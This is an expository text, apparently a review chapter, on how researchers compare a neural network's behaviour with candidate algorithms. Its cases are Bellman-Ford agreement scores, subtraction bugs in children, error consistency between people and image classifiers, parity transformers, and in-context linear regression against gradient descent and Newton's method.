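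A sample of 250 nodes would be too small even for the paired test. It would contain about 10 discriminating nodes, with perhaps 7 matches for A and 2 for B, and nine flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. The test is limited by the number of discriminating inputs, so even a huge test set may provide little evidence about which candidate is nearer if the two rarely differ.

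Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used the same test to compare their two training methods. The two networks in each of the 23 pairs started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order. Standard training succeeded in 17 pairs and the modified rule in all 23, so six pairs differed, all in favor of the modified rule. The probability that a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. Correcting for the number of comparisons in the study raised this to 0.16, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

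These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but the nodes of a graph are not. A wrong distance stored at one node may spread to every node farther along the path. The CLRS benchmark's main test for Bellman-Ford has 32 graphs with 64 nodes each, which makes 2,048 pointers but only 32 independent graphs. If errors at two nodes in the same graph have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard adjustment divides the number of pointers by 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15, leaving the equivalent of about 490 independent pointers.

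Suppose a network matched a candidate on all 2,048 pointers. If the nodes were independent, we could conclude that the disagreement rate is below about 0.15%. Without that assumption, we could conclude only that fewer than about 9% of graphs contain any disagreement. For algorithms that give one answer per graph, Veličković and colleagues generated 64 times as many test cases to equalise the number of answers across tasks. Those tasks therefore provide far more independent evidence than Bellman-Ford does.

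A simple remedy is to resample whole graphs. The researcher draws 32 graphs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between A and B. After a few thousand such draws, the spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on which graphs happened to be in the test.

An agreement score from a single training run describes only the network that run produced. The six networks that failed on the long chains had the same architecture, training graphs and settings as the 17 that did not, so testing one network on more graphs doesn't show what another run would have learned.

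### Single pointers and whole graphs

Researchers can count matching pointers or matching graphs, where a graph counts only if every pointer matches. If a network gets each pointer right with probability 95% and the errors are independent, it gets all 16 pointers of a 16-node graph right with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. For a 64-node graph, the probability is under 4%.

Real networks show similar drops. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) trained a standard network on Bellman-Ford. It got 99% of pointers and 91% of whole graphs right on graphs with 16 nodes, but 98% of pointers and only 21% of whole graphs right on graphs with 64 nodes.

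*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) tests whether treating pointers as independent is a good enough approximation. On 64-node graphs, a network trained on Bellman-Ford got 12.4% of whole graphs right, compared with the 14.2% expected from its single-pointer accuracy if pointers were independent. The estimate was within three percentage points of the measured score for all four algorithms tested.

The approximation works less well on very large graphs. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) tested breadth-first search on random graphs with 800 nodes. Their best network got 99.3% of pointers right and 4.6% of whole graphs right, whereas with independent errors it would have got about 0.4% of whole graphs right. The errors may have been concentrated in some graphs, leaving others free of them. Differences between the five training runs could also explain the gap, because a run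 with 99.7% of pointers right would get 9% of graphs right even with independent errors. Minder and colleagues warn that scores for single nodes "can be misleading".

The choice of score also affects how clearly two candidates separate. If errors are independent, the 93% and 91% from the earlier example become:

| Pointers that must all match | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 91% |
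| 16 | 31% | 22% |
| 64 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The gap is widest for the 16-node graphs. For the 64-node graphs, both agreement scores are so close to zero that a test with 32 graphs would probably find no match with either candidate. Counting whole graphs also treats a network that differs from B at one node the same as one that differs at every node. Single pointers are therefore better for comparing candidates, as long as the analysis accounts for the links between nodes. To judge whether a user can rely on the complete answer, it is better to count whole graphs.

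A score can also be expressed as a distance. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi measured how far from the source breadth-first search stayed accurate, by finding the largest distance up to which at least 95% of the nodes at every distance were marked as reached at the right step. An average over all nodes would hide a sudden failure beyond a certain distance.

### When several answers are correct

An agreement score counts any answer that differs from the reference algorithm's as a disagreement, even if it is just as good. In breadth-first search, a node can often point to any of several neighbours that are one step closer to the source. The benchmark's reference algorithm always picks the one that comes first in the numbering.

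*Tackling GNARLy Problems* reports how often a network's answer exactly matches the reference algorithm's and how often it is correct, meaning that the reference algorithm could have produced it under some numbering of the nodes. A network trained on breadth-first search gave a correct answer for every 64-node test graph but matched the reference on only 87.4% of them. For depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, 24.2% of the answers were correct and none matched the reference.

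Ties can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of nodes have two equally short routes, and a network always finds a shortest path but picks the higher-numbered neighbour in a tie, where the reference picks the lower. The network agrees with the reference at 90% of nodes. A faulty variant that breaks ties the way the network does, but makes mistakes at 4% of nodes, none of them ties, agrees with the network at 96%. The variant looks nearer even though the network makes no mistakes.

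Accepting every pointer that appears in some correct answer can give a wrong answer a perfect score. In a triangle of nodes 0, 1 and 2, a depth-first search from node 0 can visit node 1 and then node 2, so that node 1 points to 0 and node 2 points to 1. It can also visit node 2 first, so that node 2 points to 0 and node 1 points to 2. If both nodes point to 0, each pointer appears in a correct answer, but no depth-first search would produce the pair, because the search would go from the first node it reached to the other one before returning to 0. Kujawa and colleagues therefore judge the whole answer at once.

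A program can easily check a shortest-path answer by following the pointers, confirming that every edge exists and comparing the length of each path with the shortest possible. The check shows whether the answer is correct, but not which correct algorithm the network resembles. To compare candidates, it is better to give them all the same tie-breaking rule or to leave out the tied nodes.

Ties should be rare for Bellman-Ford when the edge weights are random real numbers, because two routes then have exactly equal lengths with probability zero. Consistent with this, *Tackling GNARLy Problems* reports the same figure for correct answers and exact matches. But when Kujawa and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly to draw five shortest-path answers for each of their 64-node graphs, the answers were valid and nearly always different. It is therefore worth counting the ties in a test set before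 assuming there are none.

Near ties remain a problem even when there are no exact ties. A driver would hardly notice a 3% difference in length between two routes, but the agreement score counts choosing the slightly longer one the same as choosing a much longer one.

### Nearest on the list

Some candidate always ranks first, even on a poor list. If Mirjanić and colleagues had left out correct Bellman-Ford, one of the three faulty variants would have been the network's nearest match. The winner's agreement score therefore matters as well as its rank, and even at 93% agreement the network could be following many other procedures. If each of 1,000 nodes has two possible answers, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to differ from the correct answers at exactly 70 nodes. Most of these patterns follow no simple rule, but the score doesn't identify which one the network produces.

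When the correct algorithm has the highest agreement score, that score is the network's accuracy. The correct algorithm makes no errors, so it explains none of the network's errors. A procedure missing from the list of candidates might reproduce all of them and agree with the network 100% of the time, yet its score would be at most 7 points higher than the correct algorithm's.

Some candidates are one version of an algorithm with an adjustable constant, such as c in Decay-Ford. As c approaches 1, Decay-Ford turns into Bellman-Ford, so its agreement with any network must approach that network's accuracy. Decay-Ford might therefore lose the comparison with c = 0.9 but win it with c = 0.99. Researchers could try many values and keep the best, but its score would be partly due to luck, and they would need to test it on new graphs to find out how much.

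## What do shared mistakes show that shared right answers do not?

The correct algorithm can agree with a network's outputs more often than any faulty version does and still explain none of the network's errors. Those errors are often better evidence of what the network has learned than its right answers are, because every correct procedure gives the same right answer, while a particular wrong answer usually comes from only a few faulty procedures. In the 1970s, researchers used this to identify the faulty procedures behind schoolchildren's arithmetic mistakes.

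A pupil who subtracts correctly answers 26 to 58 − 32. Because this problem needs no borrowing, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger also answers 26, as does one who borrows ten from the next column but forgets to reduce that column. On 52 − 38, the correct method gives 14, taking the smaller digit from the larger gives 26, and borrowing without reducing the next digit gives 24.

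Suppose a careless pupil knows the correct method but gets one problem in ten wrong, and those wrong answers are spread evenly over ten numbers, including 26. This pupil answers 26 to 52 − 38 once in a hundred tries. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger answers 26 every time, so that answer is 100 times as likely to come from this pupil as from the careless one. The right answer to 58 − 32 is only 1.1 times as likely, because the careless pupil also gets that problem right 90% of the time.

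Some wrong answers reveal less than others. On 52 − 37, both faulty procedures give 25 instead of 15, because 7 − 2 and 12 − 7 are both 5, so this mistake can't show which procedure a network learned. In Bellman-Ford, a wrong pointer is weak evidence of a faulty variant when two routes are nearly tied, because noise could also cause it. With the noise assumed earlier, a variant that always picks the longer route is less than three times as likely as a noisy network to make the mistake if the routes differ by 0.01, but 5,000 times as likely if they differ by 0.10.

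### Faulty procedures in the classroom

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, argued that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one, so for 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he worked out that 8 × 6 is 48 and wrote down the 4. His teacher thought for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. The addition came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

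The researchers called such a fault a bug. According to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), saying that a pupil has a bug means predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. They accepted that a bug existed only if it generated all the answers on a test, which is a stricter standard than a high agreement score. They analysed several thousand subtraction tests with the diagnostic programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY, and their catalogue reached 89 bugs.

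Many children did not fit any of them. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, estimated that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of children. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* describes a different model, which makes simple changes to rules for correct subtraction. Excluding slips in basic number facts, it accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems. It also explained the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed in 1978 more simply, so even detailed wrong answers can fit more than one account.

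Part of the difficulty is that pupils change their procedures. VanLehn describes a third-grader who got the first four problems on a test right and then missed two that required borrowing from a zero. His two mistakes were different, and each matched a known bug. According to VanLehn, the boy had never learned to borrow across a zero and improvised when he got stuck. Someone looking for one fixed faulty procedure would have found no consistent match, although both mistakes came from the same gap in his knowledge.

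This idea also suggested a way to generate candidates instead of guessing them. Brown and VanLehn deleted pieces of the correct procedure and added a small set of repairs that a stuck pupil might try, such as skipping the step. The theory had to produce the bugs that children have without producing absurd ones that no expert would expect. It generated 22 of the 89 known bugs. An extension raised this to 43, but Brown and VanLehn left it out of the theory because they had chosen its conditions to fit the data. Even for a subject as small as subtraction, a principled list of candidates missed most of the known faulty procedures.

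### Error consistency

For many tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, nobody has a list of faulty procedures to compare a network with. Researchers can still check whether two systems fail on the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with error consistency, which adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to compare people's answers to questionnaires.

The observed overlap is the share of inputs on which the two systems are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

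expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two systems are each 93% accurate and are both right or both wrong on 90% of inputs. The expected overlap is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.870, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.870)/(1 − 0.870), or about 0.23. The inputs divide up like this:

| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
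| First system right | 88% | 5% |
| First system wrong | 5% | 2% |

If their errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on about 0.5% of inputs. They fail together four times as often as that, even though a kappa of 0.23 may look low. Kappa is 1 if two systems fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less. At 93% accuracy it cannot fall below −0.08, because errors are so rare that little overlap is expected by chance.

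Kappa removes the correct algorithm's advantage in an agreement score. The correct algorithm never fails, so its observed and expected overlap with a network both equal the network's accuracy. Its kappa is therefore 0, and only faulty variants can score higher.

Random errors also make kappa harder to interpret, because a low value can mean either different procedures or the same procedure with a lot of noise. Geirhos and colleagues take a kappa of zero to mean that two systems use different strategies, which is true of systems whose errors follow from their procedures. But two copies of Bellman-Ford with independent noise spread evenly over all nodes also have a kappa of 0. If they guess at the same 14% of nodes, as in the earlier example, kappa rises to 0.46.

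### People and image classifiers

To judge a kappa between a person and a network, it helps to know how consistent people are with each other. Geirhos and colleagues used an experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They gave the same images to 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and to CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. In the hardest images for a comparison, the shape came from one object and the surface texture from another. On 1,280 of these, the average values were:

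| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People presumably recognise objects in broadly the same way, yet they score only 0.331 when compared with one another, so that is a practical ceiling for any network. ResNet-50 scored about a fifth of that when compared with people. CORnet-S led a benchmark of similarity to the primate brain, but its errors were much closer to ResNet-50's than to a person's. On silhouettes the gap between networks and people was smaller, and more accurate networks made more human-like errors. On line drawings and on images with conflicting textures, accuracy made no difference to how human-like the errors were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably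 used different strategies.

In 2020, people averaged 75% accuracy on silhouettes, while the networks averaged 54%. Newer models have closed such gaps. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on photographs with six kinds of artificial distortion, such as rebuilding a picture out of small unrelated ones, and compared them with 19 people who completed 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best people.

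Their errors have also become more human-like, though less reliably. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the answers of 45 models on 80 silhouettes with those of the ten people from the earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also reached the human ceiling for kappa, while the other 30 had a median kappa of 78% of that ceiling. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model made less human-like errors. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 80 images, and silhouettes were already among the images on which networks erred most like people.

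The ceiling depends on how people take the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 960 questions about images, most with two options, and measured how consistent one person was with the majority of the others. Kappa was 0.37 when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 0.63 when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.331 above, because a majority's answers vary less than a single person's.

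Kang and colleagues also tested 20 models. On about 370 questions, one of them, SigLIP, disagreed with the majority of the people who had only glimpsed the image. Random errors at SigLIP's accuracy would have produced about 430 disagreements, so kappa was about 0.13. SigLIP and the other models of its type process the image before they receive the question, and their errors overlapped most with those of people who had only a glimpse. The errors of models that read the image and question together overlapped most, on average, with those of people who took their time. These results do not establish that each type of model sees as the matching group of people does, because the first type's accuracy is enough to predict roughly the overlap it showed. Kang and colleagues draw no conclusions about shared mechanisms.

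### Failing together in different ways

Kappa records whether two systems both failed, but not whether they gave the same wrong answer. Four of the bugs that VanLehn analyses show how much this can hide. All four pupils subtract correctly until they have to borrow from a zero, and then each does something different:

| What the pupil does instead of borrowing from a zero | 345 − 129 | 207 − 69 |
|---|---|---|
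| Borrows correctly | 216 | 138 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 216 | 142 |
| Writes 0 in that column | 216 | 140 |
| Changes the zero to 1 and carries on | 216 | 158 |
| Leaves the zero as it is and carries on | 216 | 148 |

The four faulty procedures fail on exactly the same problems, so any two of them have a kappa of 1. They give four different answers to 207 − 69, but a teacher who looked only at the marks would think the pupils were making the same mistake.

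The same thing happens in the earlier example of a network that is 93% accurate and a faulty variant that is wrong at 4% of nodes. Both are wrong at 1.2% of nodes, which gives a kappa of 0.18. They choose the same wrong pointer at 0.8% of nodes, or two-thirds of their shared failures. Reporting that fraction next to kappa would recover much of the missing information, provided there were several plausible wrong answers. With only two options, as in most of the questions Kang and colleagues used, two systems that both fail always give the same wrong answer, so the fraction is always 1 and adds no information.

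Even identical mistakes can come from different strategies. A pupil who wrongly answers 26 to 52 − 38 might swap the 2 and the 8 before subtracting, or count up from the smaller digit to the larger. Both methods give the same answer on every problem.

Two systems may also fail together because some inputs are hard for almost any method. The highest kappa Geirhos and colleagues found, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. They concluded that the networks they tested all used fairly similar strategies. But they also noted that copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, often differ substantially inside, and they left the reason open. High error consistency is evidence of a similar strategy, but the evidence is much stronger if other plausible strategies would avoid the shared mistakes.

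### A transformer that counts ones

A comparison of this stronger kind uses parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) introduced a programming language whose compiler turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote three programs for parity. Two go through the sequence one position at a time and flip a stored bit whenever they reach a one. These two differ in whether they identify a position by its number in the sequence or relative to its neighbours. The third, Sum + Modulo, counts all the ones at once and then looks up whether the count is even or odd.

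All three programs are correct as written. To find out what training could teach, Shaw and colleagues removed every part of each program that it did not need on the training set, which contained sequences of up to 20 digits. Sum + Modulo lost its entries for counts above 20, since no training sequence had that many ones. The program that uses position numbers lost every position after the 20th. The program that uses relative positions lost nothing it needed for longer sequences. The pruned programs give different results on two sequences of 30 digits:

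| Pruned program | 10 ones | 25 ones |
|---|---|---|
| One position at a time, relative positions | Works | Works |
| One position at a time, numbered positions | Fails | Fails |
| Sum + Modulo | Works | Fails |

Shaw and colleagues then trained several kinds of transformer on inputs and answers alone and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40 digits. All of them behaved much like the pruned Sum + Modulo program. They handled some longer sequences, but not those with more ones than any training sequence contained. Some of the transformers had enough layers to run the relative-position program on longer sequences, so their architecture did not rule out that program.

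Parity has only two answers, so a single wrong one is almost no evidence of which algorithm produced it. The better evidence is which sequences cause failures. If length caused them, 30 digits with 10 ones would be as hard as 30 digits with 25. The transformers don't match the pruned program exactly, because they handled longer sequences only to some degree, while the program handles any length as long as the number of ones is familiar. Another procedure that depends on the number of ones might also explain the transformers' failures.

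The transformers behaved like the Sum + Modulo program, which needs the fewest layers but has 31 rules after pruning, compared with 7 for the relative-position program. This counts against the simple guess that training will find the program with the fewest rules. It fits a hypothesis from *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) that training is best at finding shallow procedures that do many things in parallel.

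Saldyt and Kambhampati describe comparing a network with simpler, imperfect programs as a stronger way to study faithfulness than asking only whether it matches the correct algorithm. The comparison gives a more specific hypothesis about what the network does, but in the parity experiment the evidence for that hypothesis still comes only from the networks' behavior. Shaw and colleagues did not show that the transformers trained on answers alone contain a count of the ones.

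They did test the pruning method in a separate experiment. For each of the three programs, they trained part of a transformer to reproduce the program's intermediate states, and it generalised as the pruned version predicted. Pruning can therefore produce faulty variants based on the training data instead of a researcher's guess. It might work well for the Bellman-Ford network, because that network's clearest weakness was at distances that were rare in training.

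## Which learning method does a transformer resemble when it learns from examples in its prompt?

Besides learning a fixed task such as parity, a transformer can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. If the prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow one unknown rule, and then a new x, a suitably trained transformer predicts the matching y. The network's weights don't change during this process, so any learning has to happen in the calculations it performs while processing the prompt. Since 2022, researchers have compared these predictions with those of textbook learning methods and reached conflicting conclusions about which method transformers resemble.

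### The task and the candidates

Most of the experiments use linear regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them, written w·x. If the weights w are (3, −1), the input (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Every prompt has its own w, which is not part of the transformer's input.

Four methods for finding w are relevant here. For a set of examples, let S be the average of xxᵀ, the d-by-d table of products of pairs of input numbers, and let b be the average of y times x.

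| Method | What it does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Minimises the squared error on the examples | w = S⁻¹b |
| Ridge regression | Does the same with a penalty λ on large weights | w = (S + λI)⁻¹b |
| Gradient descent | Starts from w = 0 and repeatedly takes a step downhill | w ← w + η(b − Sw) |
| Newton's method | Refines an estimate M of S⁻¹ | M ← 2M − MSM, with w = Mb |

Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method is second-order because it also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

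When there are fewer than d examples, many rules fit them perfectly. After the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2, the weights could be (1, 1), (2, 0) or (0, 2). Least squares conventionally picks the smallest weights, here (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero and ridge regression with a tiny penalty reach the same weights.

### Comparing predictions that are numbers

Two systems that output real numbers almost never give exactly the same answer, so counting matches is useless. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, used two distances instead. One is the squared prediction difference, which is the average of

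(A's prediction − B's prediction)²

over random prompts and new inputs. The other compares implied weights. The researchers kept the examples in a prompt fixed, recorded the transformer's predictions for many new inputs, and worked out which w would best reproduce those predictions. They could then measure the squared distance between this w and a candidate's, even if the transformer stores no such list anywhere.

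The main network had 16 layers and was trained on prompts of 40 examples, with d = 8 and no noise. By both measures, it was very close to least squares for almost any number of examples. The squared difference between their predictions was below 0.01, with the variance of y equal to 1. Predictors that average the labels of the nearest examples were much further from the transformer. With fewer than eight examples, the transformer's predictions also matched those given by the smallest weights that fit the examples.

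When the researchers added noise to y, ridge regression became the best match for the transformer, with a larger penalty for more noise. Statistical theory gives the best penalty as λ = σ²/(nτ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, τ² is the variance of the rule's weights and n is the number of examples. This penalty matched the transformer best at every noise level tested. Ridge regression with this penalty approaches least squares as the noise goes to zero, so it also describes the result without noise.

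A network with one layer came closest to one step of gradient descent, though the match was not good. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. But the only versions of gradient descent tested were a single step on all the examples and a single pass through them one at a time. The comparison did not include Newton's method or gradient descent run for many steps, so it could not show how the deeper networks arrived at their answers.

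### Easy and ill-conditioned data

A case with two weights shows when the candidate methods give different results. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The error surface is then a long valley, steep across and nearly flat along its floor. Gradient descent with step size 1 finds the weight in the steep direction in one step. In the flat direction, each step removes 1% of the remaining error in the weight, so ten steps recover 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of it, or about 10%.

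| Method | Weight recovered, steep direction | Weight recovered, flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps | 100% | 9.6% |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | 91% | 9.1% |
| Ten Newton iterations, starting from M = I | 100% | 99.997% |
| Least squares | 100% | 100% |

Gradient descent that stops early looks much like ridge regression here, since both neglect the flat direction. The networks with two to four layers might therefore have been running a few steps of some iterative method, with ridge regression merely the closest match among the methods compared.

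If both curvatures were 1, a single gradient step would find both weights exactly, and no comparison of outputs could distinguish that step from Newton's method or least squares. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and data with a high condition number, such as the 100 in this example, are called ill-conditioned. Short prompts rarely have equal curvatures, even when the inputs are drawn from a distribution that varies equally in all directions. With 40 such examples and d = 20, the curvatures range from about 0.09 to 2.9 according to random-matrix theory, a ratio of about 34.

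Ill-conditioned data don't help much in distinguishing gradient descent from least squares if the researcher looks only at predictions. Suppose both true weights are 1. After ten gradient steps, the weight in the flat direction is off by 0.904. But new inputs have a variance of only 0.01 in that direction, so the squared prediction difference from least squares is 0.01 × 0.904², or 0.008, which is under 1% of the average squared output. The squared distance between the implied weights is 0.82, a hundred times as large, because it isn't scaled down by the inputs' small variance in the flat direction, where the two methods disagree.

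### Gradient descent or a second-order method?

The case for gradient descent starts from a piece of algebra. One step from w = 0 gives w = ηb, so the prediction for a new input x is

η × average over the examples of yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The method compares the new input with each example and averages the labels, giving more weight to similar examples. In much the same way, an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, scores earlier items against the current one and adds up their contents in proportion to the scores. Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax first, while linear attention uses them directly.

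Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent exactly. They trained such a layer on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. It made almost the same predictions as a gradient step, with the same error, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Its learned weights also matched those constructed in the proof, apart from rescalings that cancel out. Matching weights are much stronger evidence than similar outputs, but this result comes from a single layer without softmax. The researchers hypothesised that transformers in general learn this way, but expected their results on linear attention to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

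Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, reached the opposite conclusion using a standard 12-layer transformer, d = 20 and up to 40 examples. To compare two methods, they listed each one's errors as the examples accumulated and measured the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if the errors differ only in overall size. They also trained a new output stage for every layer, so that each layer yielded a prediction, and looked for the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to that layer's.

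Each layer from 3 to 9 added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially over these layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. On ill-conditioned data with a condition number of 100, the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on the easier data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. The flat directions differed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not have memorised a correction for them.

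The cosine similarity is a weak test because the large early errors dominate it. Without noise, least squares makes no errors once it has seen 20 examples in 20 dimensions. Before that, its expected squared error after t examples is 20 − t, which adds up to 190 over t = 1 to 19. If a transformer matched all those early errors and then had a squared error of 0.01 at each of the remaining 21 positions, the cosine would still be about 0.999. Fu and colleagues found the same trend with implied weights, which give every position equal importance. At the later layers, gradient descent with enough steps was about as similar to the transformer as Newton's method was.

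If Newton's method starts from M = ηI, k iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps of size η, so three more iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight. Fu and colleagues used a different starting estimate, so the equality is not exact in their experiment, but it explains why the number of matching Newton iterations grew linearly with depth while the number of matching gradient steps grew exponentially. Either method could have produced the final predictions. The evidence for a second-order method is that 12 layers are too few for thousands of gradient steps, unless one layer can do hundreds at once.

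BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also matched the layers at a steady rate, so we can't conclude from that argument that the transformer uses Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues claimed only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

Part of the disagreement was about names. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noticed that deeper linear networks do better than plain gradient descent, and called the improved rule GD++. Each layer updates the predictions and also shrinks the inputs, more in the steep directions than in the flat ones. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ can reach an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. This is as fast as a second-order method, whereas gradient descent needs a number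 of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε).

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found the same rule in a different way. They trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression. Then they rounded and simplified the learned weights until they could read off an explicit update, which reproduced the contents of every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. With the settings from their proof, the condition number in the two-weight example would fall from 100 to 45, 20, 9 and 4 over four layers. Lutz and colleagues regard the rule as closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent, partly because it never stores an estimate of w for gradient descent to update.

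For linear transformers, the rule is fairly clear, but people disagree about what to call it. One layer takes a gradient step, and several layers together converge at a second-order rate. Fu and colleagues studied a standard transformer, which has softmax attention and additional non-linear layers. The evidence about that model comes from its predictions, not from a rule extracted from its weights.

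### Can implement and does implement

Several of these papers contain a construction, a proof that some setting of a transformer's weights carries out a given method exactly. Akyürek and colleagues constructed single steps of gradient descent and of ridge regression, and Fu and colleagues constructed k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs the exact least-squares formula for a simple regression task from linear attention. All four candidates have constructions, so having one does not make a candidate more likely to be the method that training produces. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes universality in the more general theorems as "a possibility result, not a training guarantee".

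There are reasons to doubt that the trained networks follow the constructions. The Newton construction needs k + 8 layers for k iterations, so a 12-layer transformer would manage four, yet the trained one performed like 21. It must have used a more efficient procedure, or one that only resembles Newton's method. The width that Akyürek and colleagues' ridge construction requires grows with the square of d, but trained networks came close to ridge regression with a width of only 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that training finds more efficient solutions than theirs.

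Training may also fail to find a method that the architecture can express. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) lists this and the differences in architecture as the two reasons why results from simplified settings may not carry over to standard transformers.

### Precision and unfamiliar inputs

Stricter tests have found large gaps between transformers and all the candidate methods. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, even with enough examples to fully determine the rule. Gradient descent's error was nine orders of magnitude smaller. Akyürek and colleagues' squared prediction difference of less than 0.01 is compatible with this result, because an error of 10⁻⁵ is a thousand times smaller than 0.01.

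The gap rules out a transformer that runs gradient descent or Newton's method accurately for as long as needed. But a network that runs a few rough steps of either could still get stuck at an error of 10⁻⁵, and training does little to reduce errors that small. Liu and colleagues found that transformers had difficulty learning even to multiply pairs of numbers precisely, so any method built from multiplications would have the same problem.

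Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the inputs instead. They trained a transformer on prompts whose 20-dimensional inputs all lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the other ten dimensions. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces, but the transformer did well in the one it was trained on and badly in the other. Its error rose gradually as the researchers shifted the inputs from the first subspace toward the second.

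Hill and colleagues found that a transformer did not match a procedure that performs least squares on the familiar part of an input and ignores the rest. Even on familiar inputs, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once the prompt contained enough examples to determine the rule. With fewer examples, all the methods performed about equally well, so a test with short prompts would not have revealed the difference.

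These results are strong evidence against the claim that the transformer learned least squares as a general procedure, but weaker evidence about what it does on familiar prompts. The network was never trained to handle the other ten dimensions, so they could disrupt a calculation that otherwise works. The single linear layer in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment kept matching gradient descent on inputs of unfamiliar size, but changing the size of inputs is a much milder test than moving them into directions absent from training.

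### Mixtures of candidates

The method a transformer most resembles can also change during training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a fixed set of rules instead of drawing a new one for every prompt. A network can then do well in two ways. A memorising predictor considers only the rules in the training set and identifies which ones fit the examples. A generalising predictor allows any rule from the wider distribution, which for linear regression makes it ridge regression.

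Suppose d = 1 and training used only two rules, w = −1 and w = 2. The prompt has one example, x = 1 and y = 2, and both the noise and the wider distribution of weights have variance 1. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to w = 2, so it predicts 1.97 for another input of 1. Ridge regression, the generalising predictor, halves the least-squares estimate of 2 and predicts 1. If a transformer predicts 1.7, its prediction is 72% of the way from the generalising prediction to the memorising one.

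With many outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues measured this position as

½ + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / [2·d(G, M)]

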